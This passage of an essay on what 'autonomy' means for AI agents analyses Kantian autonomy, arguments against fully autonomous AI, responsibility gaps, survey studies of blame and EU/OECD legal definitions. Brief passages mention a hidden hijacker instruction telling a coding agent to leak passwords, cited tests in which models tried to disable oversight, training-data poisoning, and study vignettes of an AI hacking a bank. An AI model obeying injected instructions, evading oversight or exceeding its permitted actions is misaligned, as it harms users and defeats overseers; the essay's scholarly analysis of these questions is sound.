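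In the passage Benossi and Bernecker rely on, though, the maker is God and the automaton is a human being. Kant feared that if God created people and time applied to things in themselves, a person would be a thinking puppet, like the mechanical figures of the inventor Vaucanson. He avoided this conclusion by denying the premise about time, not by denying that people have a maker. So on his view, having a maker can't by itself rule out autonomy. Benossi and Bernecker have a stronger argument when they ask whether a robot can make a law binding on itself, but they offer little evidence that no robot ever could.

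Ryan Tonkens objected to the whole project in 2009. According to White's *Autonomous Reboot*, the challenge is that a Kantian machine would have to be both rational and free, while machine ethicists want one that is perfectly ethical and not merely reliable. These demands are in tension because an agent that is free in the way people are can choose wrongly. Guaranteeing that it won't would seem to remove either its freedom or the need for that freedom.

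Tonkens also argues that building such a machine would violate Kant's ethics, because a machine with a rational will would be an end in itself, yet its makers would have created it merely as a means to their purposes. White disputes this. The charge depends on the word "merely". An employer uses the employee in D as a means, but not merely as one, since she agreed to the job and can leave it. Parents have sometimes wanted children to help on the farm without treating them merely as a means. The charge seems strong against a company that builds a rational being and gives it no way to refuse its work, and much weaker if the being can refuse. It applies to today's agents only if they have rational wills.

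### More autonomy and less danger

People who write about levels of autonomy usually treat a higher level as more dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, want stronger oversight as autonomy rises. Hooker and Kim instead see danger in a lack of autonomy. Their example is a robot carer that microwaves its owner's cat to make dinner. The robot was independent, because it found its own means to the goal it was given, but it lacked the autonomy that would have made it reject the plan.

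Suppose a hijacker's hidden instruction tells the coding agent in C to send out its users' passwords. An agent that is merely independent may well comply. An agent with the autonomy that Hooker and Kim describe would first examine its reasons, find that sending the passwords interferes with the plans of the people who trusted it with them, and refuse. Danger therefore rises with independence but falls with Kantian autonomy. If one person says that more autonomous agents are more dangerous and another says they are less dangerous, the two may agree about every agent and only mean different things by "autonomous".

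It is less certain how far the danger would fall. If an autonomous agent can knowingly do wrong, as Kant thought, its autonomy gives it a decisive reason to behave well but doesn't guarantee that it will. It can also make honest mistakes, since the ambulance's judgment about using its siren depends on what it believes about other drivers. Hooker and Kim also hold that coercion which prevents only unethical behaviour doesn't compromise anyone's autonomy. They sensibly limit this rule. A robot may grab a thief's arm, but it may not lock a tax cheat in a closet, because that would also stop him from doing many innocent things. Even so, a machine that was confidently wrong about whether people were acting ethically could restrain many of them under this rule.

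Hooker and Kim don't claim that anyone can or should build such a machine. They call the task "extremely daunting" and suspect efforts may succeed only in limited domains such as driving or household chores. Until such a machine exists, they recommend applying the ethical principles to the people who design machines.

If someone built a machine with Kantian autonomy, its developers would have trouble telling it apart from one that only recites good reasons, so they would have grounds to keep the approval prompts for a while. The machine could accept that arrangement for the same reason as the employee in D, without becoming less autonomous.

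## Arguments and laws that depend on the meaning of autonomy

Hooker and Kim hold that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, while two position papers from 2025 conclude that nobody should build a fully autonomous one. All three papers could be right, because they use "autonomous" in different senses. A reader can test the two arguments against full autonomy by keeping to one sense of the word and checking whether every premise is still plausible.

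### The argument from ceding control

Mitchell and colleagues go through fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and ask what happens to each as an agent moves up their scale, which grades how far the model determines a program's steps. They judge that threats to privacy, safety and security rise with the level. Efficiency could go either way, because an accurate agent saves people time and an inaccurate one makes work for them. Their argument against the highest level is roughly this:

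1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. People cede all control to a fully autonomous agent.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify those risks.
4. Therefore nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

In the first premise, autonomy has to mean independence, because the premise is about people giving up the power to check or stop what an agent does. Mitchell and colleagues support it with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The computers had no aims of their own and weren't especially capable, but they would have been dangerous if nobody had checked them.

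The premise also holds only when other things are equal. Nobody controls the backup script at two in the morning, but it can't do much harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this by rating an agent's efficacy separately from its autonomy. The efficacy rating depends on how much the agent can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is, so a program that executes trades worth millions ranks above one that only recommends them. They would accept full autonomy only in a system with contained efficacy and limited, robustly aligned capabilities.

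The meaning of "fully autonomous" shifts in the second premise. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, an agent is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code. The coding agent that needs approval for every command (case B) does this, yet its programmer has given up very little control, so the second premise is false under this definition. The third premise is also hard to defend, because programmers plainly benefit from such agents.

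Suppose instead that an agent is fully autonomous only if no human can constrain or stop it. The second premise is then true by definition. The third is plausible, because people can get most of what they want from an agent while keeping the power to switch it off. The argument still works, but its conclusion no longer covers the coding agent with standing permission (case C), because the programmer can interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues probably have mainly this definition in mind, since they call for reliable override systems and want to preserve useful "semi-autonomous functionality".

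The argument fails if autonomy means capability or self-governance. A company can put a more capable model behind the same approval prompts without ceding any control. The employee in case D governs herself, although her supervisor approves each step and so keeps a great deal of control over her work.

Mitchell and colleagues still bring in self-governance when they cite Totschnig for the claim that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous. They infer that anyone trying to build it opposes their position. That doesn't follow, because Totschnig means that such a machine would choose its own goals, and it could do that while still needing permission to act, as the employee does. Mitchell and colleagues then propose that humans keep some control over any such system, which Totschnig's claim doesn't rule out.

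### The argument from a machine's own objectives

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) starts with four philosophical theories of autonomy. On a procedural theory, a person is autonomous if she acts on the desires she wants to have, whatever they are. A substantive theory also requires the right values or valid norms. The other two are Kant's theory and relational theories, which take a person's social ties into account.

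They then grade AI on a three-level scale that Zeigler proposed in 1990 for intelligent control systems. A Level 1 system achieves objectives that someone has set, a Level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a Level 3 system develops its own objectives. This scale doesn't follow from any of the four theories. A system that picked objectives at random would arguably reach Level 3, but it wouldn't be autonomous under any of those theories.

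Adewumi and colleagues define fully autonomous AI as Level 3 AI "without responsible human oversight". Their twelve arguments against it combine into one:

1. A fully autonomous AI develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.
2. An AI that develops its own objectives may adopt one that is disastrous for humanity.
3. AI without oversight also does other harm, such as amplifying social bias or putting people out of work.
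4. Responsible human oversight limits all these harms.
5. Therefore AI must not be fully autonomous.

The second premise requires something close to self-governance, or at least the ability to set objectives, while the third requires only independence. A face recognition program can be less accurate for some races and genders while pursuing exactly the objective its makers gave it, and a bookkeeping program can replace clerks while doing the same. Adewumi and colleagues concede that lethal weapons at Level 2 would be an existential threat if nobody responsible oversaw them. If so, the argument depends mostly on the missing oversight and very little on Level 3.

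They support the second premise with tests of leading models, which they cite as examples of AI changing its goals, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one result, as they describe it, models tried to disable oversight when "strongly nudged to pursue a goal". Those models used forbidden means and took independence that nobody had granted them, but they were pursuing a goal that someone had given them, not developing their own.

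If "autonomous" means independent throughout, the argument still holds but leads to a broader conclusion, that no AI at any level should work without responsible oversight. It is unclear how much this would forbid, because Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and others to decide what oversight each use requires. If the word means developing one's own objectives, the argument gives a reason to worry about Level 3 but not to ban it, because Adewumi and colleagues would accept a Level 3 system that people properly oversee.

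One of the twelve arguments supports opposite conclusions depending on the meaning of autonomy. Here Adewumi and colleagues argue against full autonomy on the grounds that attackers can slip manipulated examples into a model's training data. They then remark that an AI under such outside influence is arguably not autonomous. On that view, a model that resisted the attack would be both safer and more autonomous.

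Their reply to Hooker and Kim has a similar problem. They object that humans are autonomous, yet wars and discrimination have continued for generations. Hooker and Kim would answer that unethical acts were never autonomous, so wars and discrimination are not counterexamples. A better reply is that the two papers don't conflict, because a machine could develop its own objectives without ever testing its reasons, and Hooker and Kim never claimed that such a machine would be ethical.

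The table sets out four uses of "fully autonomous" and applies them to two of the test cases.

| Work | What full autonomy requires | C. Coding agent with standing permission | D. Employee whose supervisor approves each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running new code, beyond predefined constraints | Yes, unless the programmer's power to interrupt is a constraint | Yes, unless approval is a constraint |
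| Adewumi and colleagues | Developing one's own objectives, without responsible oversight | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Performing all tasks without oversight or control | No | No |
| Totschnig | Choosing one's own final goal | Probably not | Yes |

### Whether an autonomous system makes people less responsible

When an agent causes damage, its developer or user may protest that it acted autonomously. The protest relies on an argument like this:

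1. The system acted autonomously.
2. When a system acts autonomously, the system determines what it does, and its developer and user don't.
3. People are responsible only for what they determine.
4. Therefore the developer and user are not responsible, or are less so.

The usual evidence for the first premise is a log showing that nobody approved the action, which establishes independence. But if autonomy is independence, the second premise is false, because a programmer who gave the agent standing permission determined that it would run unchecked. Similarly, if a driver parks on a hill without setting the handbrake and the car rolls away, we blame her even though she wasn't steering.

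Autonomy in the sense of capability doesn't support the argument either. If a developer's tests show that a model can break into banks without help, the developer knows more about the danger and is, if anything, more responsible.

The second premise is most plausible if autonomy means self-governance. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour decides to burgle a house with it, the burglary is the neighbour's doing. Courts often reason this way about other people's free and deliberate acts. But the law in many countries makes employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even though employees govern themselves. The argument also uses a log of approvals to support its first premise, and that log is evidence only that the agent acts independently, not that it governs itself as the second premise requires.

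Andreas Matthias made a more careful case in 2004, when he described a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do, so we can't fairly hold them responsible for its actions. His argument relies on learning and unpredictability, not on the absence of an operator. It has some force when nobody could have anticipated even the general kind of harm. But a developer who can't predict a system's behavior still decides whether to release it, and is responsible for that decision.

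Feng and colleagues report that scholars are concerned that accountability for an AI system's actions becomes harder to trace. That is a different problem from whether anyone is responsible, since a person may be fully responsible even if investigators can't find them.

Air Canada tried a version of the protest in 2024, after a chatbot on its website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. According to the Canadian tribunal that heard the case, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. In California, a law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. This seems right, because the word "autonomously" tends to obscure those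 questions.

### How people assign blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people judge such cases. In five online studies, English-speaking participants in Britain and the United States each read a story in which money disappeared from hundreds of bank accounts, usually because an AI system had hacked them after an exchange with a user. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

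The second study compared three versions of the story. In the low-agency version, Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank. In the medium version, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI itself decided to hack the bank. In the high version, he mentioned only that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI then formed its own aim of gaining influence and hacked the bank to pay for it. The three groups had 54, 56 and 52 members, a total of 162, although the paper gives the number recruited as 159.

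| Version | AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither goal nor means | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| Medium | Means | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| High | Goal and means | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

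When the AI chose the means, the user's blame rating fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by about 26. When the AI also chose the goal, neither party's average rating for cause or blame changed by more than three points. The groups had just over fifty participants each, so they may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Carro and Lagnado varied what they call self-directedness, which they take to cover freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals and means. The step from medium to high, in which the AI acquires its own goal, comes closest to self-governance. None of the versions mentions anyone approving the AI's steps, so the results don't show how people would judge the coding agent with and without approval prompts. The AI could hack the bank in every version, so its capability stayed the same.

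A more serious limitation is that the user's request also changes between the low and medium versions, from an order to commit a crime to a vague but innocent request. Someone who asks a friend to rob a bank deserves more blame than someone who asks a friend to raise some money, however autonomous the friend is. The fall in the user's blame may therefore be due to his innocence rather than the AI's autonomy. The step from medium to high avoids this problem because the user is innocent in both versions, and that step made no detectable difference.

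In the third study, the AI and the human swapped roles. When the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the bank, participants gave the human 94 points of blame, while the AI had received 74 for the same decision. People seem to hold a human more responsible than a machine for the same choice, as one would expect if they assume that only the human is fully self-governing, though the study didn't measure that assumption directly.

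The fourth study added a developer. In its medium version, the developer had skimped on security testing, and the user went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and the user 36. The user got less blame than in the second study, although he had now also left the AI unsupervised. In the low version, tests had revealed the danger and the developer released the system anyway, but the developer's blame was almost the same, at 78.

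Carro and Lagnado conclude that their findings run counter to the responsibility gap, since participants still held humans responsible. But Matthias's claim is about whom we can justly blame, and a survey of whom people do blame can't refute it. The findings do suggest that a developer who cites an AI system's autonomy as a defense will have trouble persuading a jury.

### The European and OECD definitions

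Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to Recital 12, this means that the system's actions are partly independent of people and that it has some capability to work "without human intervention". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quote this explanation.

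This definition describes independence by design, as Feng and colleagues' does, but it also mentions capabilities. These are capabilities for working without people, not for doing difficult things, so a simple program could have them. The definition does not require a system to have aims of its own.

The Act requires very little autonomy. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, a law firm's summary, explains that the definition excludes systems requiring full manual control and includes those with some independence. Under the guidelines, a system is autonomous enough if it generates an output that no human has exactly specified, even if a human enters all the inputs. The coding agent in B meets this requirement because it composes its own commands. The backup script probably does too, but it isn't an AI system, because the definition also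 requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, so courts may read the Act differently.

A low threshold for autonomy suits the Act, because if "autonomy" meant the absence of human approval, a company could avoid the Act by adding an approval prompt.

The meaning matters more in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be commensurate with the risks, the context of use and the "level of autonomy". If that level measures how little people are involved, Article 14 is circular in the same way as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal, because adding oversight would reduce the oversight required. This problem doesn't arise if the level measures how far a system could operate without people. Recital 12 mentions both independence and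 capabilities, so it permits either reading, but only the capability reading makes good sense of Article 14.

The EU modelled its definition on the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Since 2023, the OECD's definition has covered autonomy in a separate sentence: AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". A 2024 memorandum explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once humans have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process.

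The OECD also uses "autonomy" to mean independence, but it includes learning, which the EU treats separately as adaptiveness. It assumes that somebody has delegated the autonomy to the system. Ferreira would say that such a system isn't autonomous, because whoever delegated the task usually keeps authority over it. The OECD's explanation is slightly circular because it uses "autonomy" to define autonomy, but its reference to human involvement makes the intended sense clear enough.

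### The case against levels

Some critics object to the levels themselves. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed research on levels of autonomy in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It found the levels unhelpful for designing systems and recommended abandoning them.

One of the Board's reasons was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may hold its course without help while an operator chooses what it photographs and a commander decides whether it may cross a border. The level can also change during a mission, for example if a pilot takes over for the landing. The Board also complained that levels focus designers' attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operators work together. It wanted designers to ask which decisions to delegate at each level of command, how that delegation should change over a mission,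 and what trade-offs follow.

The Board's own definition of autonomy was no clearer than the levels it rejected. It combined capability, automation and self-governance by calling autonomy a capability that lets an action be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing.

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson made further criticisms in *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (2013). The myths include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension, that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning, and that autonomy is a component engineers can install. They call "autonomous system" a misnomer because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation, while even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. The point about narrow tasks explains why the backup script rates so highly on scales that ignore task difficulty.

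Defenders of levels can reply that people need a shared way to tell agents apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones and leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues think the lack of agreed levels has already confused people about what an AI agent is, and they want developers to adopt levels widely.

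A coarse scale can work well for people who know what it leaves out. Meteorologists rate hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, which helps people prepare. But the category measures only wind speed, and people sometimes underestimate a Category 1 storm that brings severe flooding. Many autonomy scales are harder to interpret, because one level may depend on several properties and readers can't tell which of them produced it.

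The comparison doesn't answer the Board's point about the drone, since a hurricane has only one category at a time. A defender of levels could adopt SAE's practice of rating individual features instead of whole vehicles. That would help, but a drone with eight features would then have eight ratings, losing much of the simplicity that made levels attractive.

### Four ways to change the vocabulary

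The simplest remedy is to say "automation", as SAE does for vehicles. ISO/IEC similarly reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or domain of use. "Automation" doesn't suggest that a machine governs itself, and "the system was automated" would sound much less like an excuse than "the system acted autonomously". But the word doesn't separate independence from capability. People still take SAE's Level 4 to be a better system than Level 2, even though the scale is named for automation. "Automation" also covers both a script whose author fixed every step and an agent that works out its own steps, which anyone assessing their risks will want to distinguish.

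A second remedy is to keep the word "autonomy" and add a qualifier. "Operational autonomy", for example, would make clear that the claim is about how a system operates, not whose aims it has. Cihon and colleagues' "decision autonomy" is already such a term. This is probably the easiest change, because nobody has to give up a familiar word. But the qualifier has to name a kind of autonomy, not just an amount. "Full autonomy" sounds precise but has at least the four meanings in the table above. People also drop adjectives, so a headline about a report on operational autonomy may easily refer only to "autonomous machines".

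A profile of separate ratings is more informative than a single level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose rating each agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Such a profile can show that an agent has little supervision but also little power to do harm, which a single level can't. They point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools, so a rating for the model alone would mislead. However, separate ratings help only if each measures one thing, and their autonomy rating combines ability with oversight. Like Parasuraman and colleagues' four grades, a profile doesn't always produce a ranking, so a regulator who wants a single cut-off has to decide how much each rating matters. That is arguably an advantage, since the regulator then has to defend the choice openly.

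The last remedy is to keep "autonomy" as a technical term and define it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig do this in their standard AI textbook, where an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear does better than one that only follows its initial program. By this definition, the coding agent is equally autonomous with and without approval prompts, and the backup script has no autonomy.

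The definition was easier to apply when designers wrote an agent's knowledge by hand. A language model learns from text before anyone deploys it, and it isn't obvious whether what it learned is the designer's prior knowledge or the model's own.

A well-known definition of autonomy hasn't kept the word's meaning fixed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, reports that many authors rely on Russell and Norvig's textbook definition. Yet the review itself describes autonomous goal-pursuit as the capacity to complete a complex task independently by learning from the environment. That description combines capability, independence and learning, whereas the textbook definition concerns only learning.

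Specialists share the word "autonomy" with judges, customers and journalists, most of whom have never learned a technical definition of it. The technical sense of "work" in physics, in which someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does none, causes little trouble because the people who calculate with the term have all learned the definition and it doesn't affect anyone's wages.
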